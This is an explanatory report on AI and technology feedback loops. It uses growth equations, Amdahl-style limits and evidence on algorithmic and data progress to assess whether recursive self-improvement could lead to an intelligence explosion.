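# Diminishing returns and Amdahl's law in technology feedback loops

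## How technologies help to improve themselves

A technology feedback loop arises when people use a technology to build its next version. Computer chips are a familiar example. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many to place by hand, so engineers lay out and test each design with software that runs on earlier chips. Faster chips let engineers check more designs before sending one to the factory. If the new chip is faster still, they can use it to check even more designs in the next round.

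Artificial intelligence (AI) models also help to build their successors. Training a model requires a great deal of ordinary computer code to prepare the data, spread the work over thousands of chips and test the result, and existing models now write much of this code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still supply the goals, and the share of code Claude writes does not measure progress in AI. Anthropic itself cautions that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

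Anthropic also tests a small version of this loop. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times; in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. However, the task suits a machine unusually well because people set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

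The AI loop is older than these figures suggest. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The AI loop is also faster than the chip loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a software improvement can go back into research almost at once, whereas a better chip typically has to go through manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

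### The terms needed to describe a loop

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output helps to improve the system itself. If a new chip runs 10 percent faster, a design check for the next chip that would have taken ten hours takes about nine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have effects of this kind. The strength of a loop therefore matters much more than its presence. A few terms from economics help to describe that strength.

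A *stock* is the amount of something at a given moment, and a *flow* is the amount by which it changes over a period. If a laboratory rates its technology at 100 points one January and 120 the next, the stock is now 120 points and the flow was 20 points a year. An important stock in AI research is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, based on the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

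The *growth rate* is the flow divided by the stock. If the laboratory adds 20 points in a year to a stock of 100, its growth rate is 20 percent a year. If it adds another 20 points the following year, the rate falls to about 17 percent, because the stock is now 120. Keeping the growth rate constant therefore requires larger additions each year. The 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency works out to a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

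*Research effort* is the total quantity of inputs to research. For an AI company, these are mainly the work of human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI models that do research. Effort differs from spending because prices change. If a laboratory's spending rises by 50 percent while its inputs become 20 percent more expensive, its research effort rises by only 25 percent.

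*Elasticity* measures how strongly an output responds to one input while the other inputs stay the same:

elasticity = percentage change in the output ÷ percentage change in the input

Suppose a laboratory hires 10 percent more researchers, changes nothing else and finds 4 percent more improvements a year. The elasticity of its improvements with respect to researchers is then 0.4. Elasticity is strictly defined for small changes, but if it stays at 0.4 as the laboratory grows, doubling the number of researchers produces only about 32 percent more improvements. The input can also be the technology itself, and whether a loop speeds up or fades depends on how much faster new improvements arrive when the existing tools are 1 percent better.

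A *cost share* is the fraction of total spending that goes to one input. A laboratory that spends $3 million of a $10 million budget on researchers has a cost share of 0.3 for researchers. Anyone with the accounts can calculate a cost share, but finding an elasticity may take an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result in economics to infer the elasticity from the cost share. If a laboratory buys its research effort at the lowest possible cost, and doubling every input doubles the effort, then an input's cost share equals the elasticity of effort with respect to that input. In the example, 10 percent more researchers would raise research effort by about 3 percent. Real laboratories may divide their budgets less well, in which case the cost share reflects what their managers believe about each input.

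### Good's claim of an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described an extreme case of self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

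Good's premises do not establish that there would be an intelligence explosion. They give us one machine that can design a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies a further assumption that Good left implicit, that the step can repeat, so that the second machine builds a third and the third a fourth. Even repetition is not enough, because the argument does not specify how large each step is. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor achieves a gain of 5 percent, the machine after that 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, but however long the line runs, the machines only get about 21 percent better than the first.

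So a loop can exist and still fade. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have questioned Good's "unquestionably", and quotes the premise that the philosopher David Chalmers identified as the key issue, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It states that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The thesis fails for the fading line of machines, because each gain produces only half as large a gain in the next round. Whether it holds for real AI systems is an empirical question.

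Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first human-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If that number is below one, neutrons still split atoms and release more neutrons, but each generation is smaller than the last. Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in stages, and at each stage the neutron level rose for a while and then levelled off. After one last pull, the average reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down. Yudkowsky uses the pile as a simple example of a process in which the strength of the feedback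 decides the outcome, not to argue that AI resembles uranium.

He also sketches arguments for and against the loop fading. It might fade because, for many problems in computing, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. On the other hand, people who profited from agriculture or science could never reinvest the proceeds in larger or faster brains, while an AI system could reinvest its gains in its own hardware and algorithms. Past growth may therefore understate what an AI loop could do. This argument concerns what is possible and does not include an estimate of the returns.

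### Four things that go under one name

Yudkowsky also popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which people now use in different senses. The Los Angeles Times reports that some AI companies use it whenever AI helps to improve models, while others use it only when AI does that work fully autonomously. Anthropic uses the narrower sense and says that it has not reached that point. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the widest sense would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. They focus instead on self-sustaining acceleration and distinguish it from three related ideas. The definitions below follow theirs, and the examples are hypothetical.

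| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Outputs of a system today become inputs to it tomorrow | A model writes a tenth of the code for its successor |
| Automatability of research | AI could, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers | A model could do the work of all 1,000 researchers at a laboratory for the same money |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as staff or training chips | With staff and chips frozen, capability grows by 20 percent in one year, 25 percent in the next and 32 percent in the year after |
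| Intelligence explosion | Capability reaches infinity in finite time | Capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, so that infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months |

Claude's work at Anthropic is plainly a feedback loop, but it does not yet mean that research is automatable, since Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. Research is automatable if AI could do it, whether or not laboratories use AI that way. Regulation or the slow spread of new methods might keep people in research jobs long after AI could replace them.

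Cunningham and colleagues cite Good as a thinker who inferred an explosion directly from automatable research. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, research effort does not change on the day AI takes over their work at the same quality, speed and cost. Progress accelerates only if better AI then adds to that effort faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Acceleration could in principle also come before full automation, because the definition requires only that outside inputs stop growing, which allows for a fixed human staff.

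Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with code, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio reports that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check it properly. If the estimate is right, it suggests a strong loop, but it does not show whether the pace would keep rising if Anthropic stopped hiring and adding chips. This matters because AI companies have expanded quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Their rough calculation puts the present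 AI loop below self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

In the strict sense, an "intelligence explosion" is a property of certain equations, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date. No real capability becomes infinite, so any such model must fail at some point before that date. Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition and can be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that suit it and progress then stalls on the rest. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less. A tenfold speed-up that lasted two years and then faded would meet their definition, but not the one in the table.

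Most technologies come nowhere near a self-sustaining feedback loop. Electric light changed daily life, but 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that people who already have electric lights do not keep buying more and more of them. Two limits can keep a feedback loop from accelerating on its own. The easier improvements to the technology itself can run out, and the loop can depend on outside inputs that it does not speed up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, can be used to calculate the effect of those inputs.

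## When a feedback loop accelerates, holds steady or fades

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that relates the progress of a technology to the research effort that goes into it and the level it has already reached. Jones had the technology of a whole economy in mind, but economists now apply the same equation to single technologies, including AI:

rate of improvement of A = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

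A is the level of the technology, such as algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and the rate of improvement is the yearly increase in A. Jones also includes a constant on the right-hand side, but it affects only the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of improvement with respect to research effort at a given moment. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would produce improvements twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate.

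The exponent β (beta) describes how fast improvement gets harder as the technology advances. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the flow into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.4, the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve falls by 24 percent every time A doubles. This is a net effect, because better technology gives researchers better tools but also leaves them fewer easy improvements to make. When β is above zero, the better tools do not fully make up for the loss of easy improvements.

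### A fixed research effort

If R never changes, the growth rate is a fixed number divided by A^β, so it falls as A rises whenever β is above zero. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 0.4 and a first doubling of 12 months, the second doubling takes about 16 months, the third 21 and the fifth 36. The technology keeps improving, but its growth rate fades. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that β is well above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady growth requires ever more research.

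In this equation, A grows at a constant rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ ÷ β times as fast as R. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, research effort growing 10 percent a year can sustain growth in A of about 15 percent a year. In Jones's similar explanation of long-run technological growth, better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the larger population supplied more researchers.

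The ratio λ ÷ β is the return to research, r. If effort grows at a steady rate, r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort is the total number of person-years worked so far. The total matters because today's technology builds on all the earlier work, and doubling the staff overnight does not double that total.

### A technology that supplies its own research effort

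Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate a closed loop with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, AI software has become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

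Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, less than the two months the first doubling took. Improvements still get harder to find, with each doubling taking 50% more papers than the one before, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and holds steady if it takes exactly twice as many.

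Jones's equation gives the general rule. Let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and suppose that doubling A lets those chips do twice as much research. R is then proportional to A, and putting A in place of R gives:

rate of improvement of A = k × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

The constant k depends on the number of chips. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and the loop accelerates without outside help. If λ and β are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls and the loop fades. As long as β is above zero, λ exceeds β exactly when r exceeds 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is a different quantity with the same threshold of 1.

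The same formula gives the length of each doubling. At every stage of a doubling, A is twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous one, so the growth rate is 2^(λ − β) times as high. Each doubling therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ − β = 0.2, and 1.15 times as long if λ − β = −0.2. The table shows three loops in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
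|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 70 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 42 months | 242 months |

In the accelerating loop, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite total. The sum 12 + 10.4 + 9.1 + … never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.87), which is about 93 months using the unrounded ratio. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so in the equation A becomes infinite just under eight years from the start. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. On a graph it appears as a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve climbs towards but never crosses.

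The steady loop grows exponentially, but exponential growth can be slow. Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten points out in a 2018 post for CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that a savings account paying 1 percent interest also grows exponentially, yet its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". It would be a coincidence for λ to equal β exactly, so this case mainly marks the border between loops that accelerate and loops that fade.

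The fading loop can still produce large gains, though slowly. Its technology doubles ten times in 20 years, which makes it 1,024 times better than at the start. Eth and Davidson work through a faster case in which the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet AI software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

A loop with a high r can still accelerate slowly, because r, the ratio of λ to β, determines only whether the loop accelerates. How much shorter each doubling is than the last depends on the difference, λ − β. For example, a loop with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1 has r = 3, while a loop with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 has r = 1.25, but λ − β is 0.2 in both. If their first doubling takes 12 months, both follow the top row of the table.

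Human population growth is a historical example of r above 1. A larger population meant more farmers and more people who could think of better ways to farm, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* By their figures, the population took 1,100 years, starting in the year 0, to double from 200 million to 400 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They add that such acceleration is always part of an S-shaped curve, because r eventually drops below 1, for instance near a physical limit.

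The closed loop in this derivation is a simplification, because current AI systems supply only part of the research effort. The later section on Amdahl's law covers that case. If A is the efficiency of AI software, the equation describes a rapidly growing quantity of AI labour, even if the AI researchers become no more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

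### Felten's logarithmic case

Felten's main objection to an intelligence explosion concerns how much a machine's intelligence helps it design other machines. He compares machine design to chess, where the standard measure of skill is the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. Felten shows that exponential improvements in computing power and chess algorithms raised the ratings of chess computers in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years.

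If machine design works like this, multiplying a machine's intelligence by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to its skill as a designer. The rate of improvement is then proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A rise in intelligence from 1,000 units to 1,000,000 doubles the logarithm, so the machine adds units only twice as fast. But its intelligence is 1,000 times larger, so its percentage growth rate has fallen to one five-hundredth of what it was. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly like T × log(T). Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000 this rises by a factor of 2.2, compared with 2 for a straight line, so the feedback loop adds little to the growth.

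Felten finds it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, but he does not claim to know that it does. He aims to show that Good was not justified in using the word "unquestionably". The logarithm shows that a loop can be even weaker than the fading one in the table.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because Elo ratings are logarithmic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that each rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by those odds, chess computers improved exponentially over the same decades. Progress in chess therefore looks linear or exponential depending on the scale. The feedback loop depends on how much sooner a stronger machine finishes the next design, which neither scale measures.

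### The time round the loop

The growth equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems have to find the improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time* and argues that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

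If a technology's level, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year with instantaneous feedback, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvements instead take effect only once a year, each year's gain is the square of the level at the start of that year. A then rises from 1 to 2 in the first year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and after five years it passes 3 million. A is still finite on every date, because only a limited number of trips around the feedback loop fit in before then, and each adds a finite amount. The same reasoning rules out a singularity if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, whether that is a month or a second.

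A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many trips take a finite total time. Halving the time on each trip is fast enough, as with the doublings in the strict definition of an intelligence explosion. If the first trip takes 12 months and the nth takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the times also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so no singularity occurs, however much each trip adds. If the total is finite, even small gains per trip are enough, provided that A would eventually pass every level.

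A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how the generation time might shrink. Computing speed had been doubling every two years or so. If the researchers were AIs running on the computers they were improving, each doubling of speed would halve the time they needed for the next. The doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, with a singularity after four years. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of the research and the time it takes to build a chip factory.

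The generation time is different from the doubling time. The doubling time of the accelerating loop in the table falls towards zero, but this could happen with a fixed generation time if each trip brought more doublings than the last. Suppose a trip can never take less than three months. The equation gives ten doublings in 70 months and an eleventh that takes exactly three. A three-month delay would slow these doublings somewhat, but A could still grow more than a thousandfold. After that, the equation implies more than one doubling per trip, and soon hundreds, so its predictions are no longer credible and the singularity at 93 months disappears.

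Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Suppose a technology's level, A, improves at a rate proportional to A × log(A), so that its percentage growth rate is proportional to log(A). If A rises from 2 to 4 in the first year, it reaches 16 after two years, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. The logarithm and the growth rate both double every year, but A never becomes infinite. Felten's case behaves so differently because it lacks the extra factor of A.

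Only a narrow range of equations with instant feedback produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Once the generation time has a minimum, every loop that outpaces exponential growth behaves this way. A rising growth rate is therefore no sign of an approaching singularity. If an AI system's capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after, and the pattern continued, its growth rate would rise forever, but its capability would still be finite at every date.

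*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a minimum generation time as very likely. A new method of making chips takes decades to develop, and a better way of training a model takes months. The software around a model can change in seconds, but repeatedly redesigning it around the same model would soon stop producing gains. The paper sketches a plausible course in which growth speeds up as AI replaces slower human work, settles into a faster exponential when the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous, because AI research that ran ten times as fast as it does with people alone would produce a decade of progress every year.

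### Training runs as a delay

For AI software, the most obvious delay is the time needed to train a new model. Developers first train the model on large amounts of data, then adjust it with shorter training. For the most powerful models, the first stage can occupy a large data centre for several months. If every new generation of AI systems that do research took months to train, progress could not accelerate for long.

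Eth and Davidson suggest several ways round this delay. Better prompts, short additional training, and software that lets a model use tools can all bring improvements without a long training run. AI researchers might learn to modify parts of an existing model, or develop AI that relies much less on training. They could also use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. Developers already choose how long a run lasts by weighing costs against the value of finishing early, and rapid progress would make finishing early more valuable.

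Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because training time could eventually approach zero if each run is somewhat shorter than the last. But runs can keep getting shorter without approaching zero. A series that begins with runs of 60, 45, 40 and 37.5 days, for example, can continue forever without falling below 30 days. Eth and Davidson also concede that keeping r high might prevent developers from shortening the runs at all. Their proposals make a long acceleration plausible, but they do not remove the minimum generation time that rules out a singularity.

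In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining delays the acceleration. Without retraining, his rough central estimate is that AI software must double five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to λ − β = 0.2. Retraining raises the number to six. Five doublings make the research twice as fast, and the developer uses the sixth to halve the training time instead of training a more capable model. Acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer. In the worked example, each doubling would take 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.87, and the singularity would arrive after about 110 months instead of 93.

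This small effect depends on developers having shortened their training runs gradually before AI takes over the research. Davidson also builds a simple simulation in which AI takes over when a run still lasts 100 days and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. Software then takes about 16 months to reach infinity, compared with five months without retraining. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time. Software can reach infinity in this simulation because retraining is treated as a continuous process with no minimum length. The simulation can therefore show how much retraining slows a loop, but not whether a singularity is possible.

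*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes the delay in the growth equation. In the model, the help that AI gives to research today depends on how capable AI was some time ago, because an improvement must first go through testing, training and deployment. Burtsev then calculates a reproduction number, similar to the average number of new neutrons per neutron in Fermi's pile. It equals the strength of the help that reaches the next systems divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. If both are constant and capability is the logarithm of A, the number reduces to λ ÷ β, the return to research r.

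The length of the delay does not affect this threshold of 1, but it limits how fast a loop above the threshold can amplify small improvements. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the value Burtsev assumes in his main scenarios. An unexpected 1 percent gain in capability can then grow to at most about 1.5 percent after half a year and 2.25 percent after a full year, however much staff or computing power is added. Shortening the delay to three months would raise the one-year limit to about 5 percent.

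The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to the state of the loop. A company that spends heavily can advance quickly even with a reproduction number below 1, and a loop just above 1 amplifies its gains so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. A loop below 1 can also make a large difference over time. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number stays below 1, yet AI reaches a high level of capability after 74 years instead of 96. He chose the strength of the feedback for illustration rather than estimating it from data.

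Burtsev's number can also fall back below 1. In his scenarios, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the maximum that current methods can achieve, so even a strongly accelerating loop eventually fades. A new method can raise that maximum and start another period of acceleration.

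## Limits inside a technology and limits outside it

A feedback loop can fade because its technology is running out of improvements, or because research is running short of something the loop does not supply. Growth slows in both cases, but a thought experiment can tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by 20 percent in a year, and some years later it takes 2,000 of them to achieve the same percentage gain, so progress per researcher has halved. Suppose the 2,000 then get as much as they can use of every other input, such as chips, data and advice from people.

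If the researchers still achieve only 20 percent, further improvements have become harder to find, and the limit is *intrinsic*. If they achieve 40 percent, each researcher is as productive as before, so the limit was *extrinsic*. A result of 30 percent would suggest a mixture of the two.

An intrinsic limit can also be a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. If that code already runs at 50 percent efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient, however many researchers and chips they use.

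In the growth equation, β measures the intrinsic limit. The extrinsic limit depends on how much research effort rises when the technology improves. The closed loop in the previous section assumed that doubling A doubles R. If research also needs inputs that do not grow, doubling A raises R by less. Let m be the elasticity of research effort with respect to A, so that R is proportional to A^m. The growth rate is then:

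growth rate of A = k × A^(λm − β)

The loop accelerates if λm is larger than β, or equivalently if r × m is larger than 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5. If m is 1, the growth rate rises by 15 percent with every doubling of A. If m is 0.5, the growth rate falls by 7 percent with every doubling, although improvements are no harder to find than when m is 1. Supplying the missing inputs could raise m and restart the acceleration. With β = 0.8, however, the growth rate falls by 13 percent per doubling even if m is 1, and outside inputs can keep it from falling only if they keep growing.

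Cunningham and colleagues use a condition of the same form but split m into two elasticities. One measures how much algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability, and the other measures how much capability raises research effort. They expect such elasticities to fall if a critical input becomes scarce, so a loop could accelerate at first and fade later.

This report uses the labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" because there does not seem to be a standard pair of terms for this distinction. Burtsev draws a similar one in his reproduction number, where he splits the help that AI gives to research into the gain that better AI could bring if nothing stood in the way and the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. The fraction can be low for a highly autonomous system if its results fail evaluation, and high for a system with many human researchers if they check and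 adopt its results efficiently.

A survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), separates what a system can do alone from what it can do with outside help. Theoretical results suggest that a system can make limited improvements to itself without new resources. Open-ended improvement needs a continuing supply of data or computing power, continuing contact with an environment, or some ingredient that current systems lack.

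For AI, the possible extrinsic limits include the following:

- AI systems may run experiments well but still need human judgement to decide which experiments are worth running.
- New ideas need experimental compute, and a larger AI workforce has more ideas to test.
- A better algorithm may need more training compute before it produces a better model.
- The supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues.
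- Chip factories limit how quickly a better chip design becomes a larger supply of chips.
- A data centre cannot run more chips than its supply of electric power allows.
- AI companies depend on investors for much of their money, so research could slow if investors lost confidence.
- Law and politics can block construction or use, and Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in early 2026.

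Some of these inputs may grow as AI earns more money, which would bring them partly into the loop.

### Algorithms that work best at large scale

The thought experiment's answer is less clear when an improvement works much better in large training runs than in small ones. Such improvements may account for most of the recent progress in algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates from a dataset of 230 models that algorithmic efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which inventions produced that gain.

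Researchers started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. Each time, they measured how much more computing power the network needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps raised the requirement less than twofold, and all of them together raised it less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for inventions they did not test brought the total to about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

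They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the gap keeps widening at the measured rate, switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352 at the scale of training runs in 2023. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. The improvements that help equally at every scale reduced it by a further factor of only 2.6.

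Together these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The change of network and the new rule, which both depend on scale, account for 10.4 of those doublings. The earlier estimate is 6.5 times larger, and the difference could come from better data, other inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this result. Anson Ho, who was first author on the earlier estimate, notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. The 2023 figure applies to training runs more than 100,000 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues find that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25 percent in either direction, but this check assumes that the trend continues. They also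 find little research on how to tune large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

If developers stopped enlarging their training runs, they would lose access to the larger gains, and more computing power would restore it. By the thought experiment, the limit is therefore extrinsic. Yet the need for scale comes from the algorithms themselves, which suggests an intrinsic limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

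C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose AI capability is C = T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then doubles to 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000, because larger training runs can use algorithms that already existed. While training compute is the constraint, m is zero, because better algorithms do not make AI more capable and so add nothing to research effort. This can happen even if β, the intrinsic difficulty of finding those algorithms, has not changed.

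The formula also shows how measurements of algorithmic efficiency can mislead. Researchers usually estimate this efficiency as the part of capability that training compute does not explain, which is C divided by T in the simplest model. In the example, the estimate doubles from 100 to 200 when T doubles, although nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar effect for a series of Transformers that share one design but use increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer.

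Cunningham and colleagues counter the pessimistic reading by suggesting that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because computing power was growing. Researchers had no incentive to look for algorithms that needed far more computing power than they had, and could not have tested them. If computing power stopped growing, they might instead look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Slow progress at small scale would then be partly due to researchers' focus on large runs.

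This reply is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a large scale. Academic laboratories have long had reasons to improve small training runs, yet the total gain at that scale appears to be under 100-fold. A large AI workforce might do better because it could devote far more effort to the problem, but it might lack the computing power to tell which ideas work. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale tend to need the most computing power to find and validate.

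### Data as a source of progress and as a limit

Anson Ho's best guess is that better software reduces the computing power needed for a given capability about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the designs of the two language models are not very different. Algorithms that work best at scale could explain some of this gap, and better training data could explain much of the rest.

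Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should count data separately from algorithms. His main example is the language model Qwen3, which has almost the same design as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Its developers used more data, which also matched the tasks people use to test models much more closely. Millidge admits he has no detailed evidence, and he proposes an experiment that would train old and new designs on old and new data with the same computing power.

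In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model designs and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 calculations, better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The newest design and the newest data together reduced it about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold expected if the two gains multiplied.

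The experiment supports Millidge for small models and easy tests. The largest models may behave differently, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text that would crowd out better material in a small model. Patel and Han also note that many new designs were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, which does not count as an efficiency gain at small scale. Different data would probably work better for other benchmarks, such as programming tests.

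The results do not directly contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, who measure how well a model predicts text rather than how well it answers questions. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, stresses this difference and adds that they do not claim data must explain the remaining gap. Data that closely matches a benchmark can raise a model's score without making it much better at predicting other text. Anson Ho is not fully convinced that data alone explains the fast progress, because some estimates remain high even after attempts to exclude models trained on other models' output.

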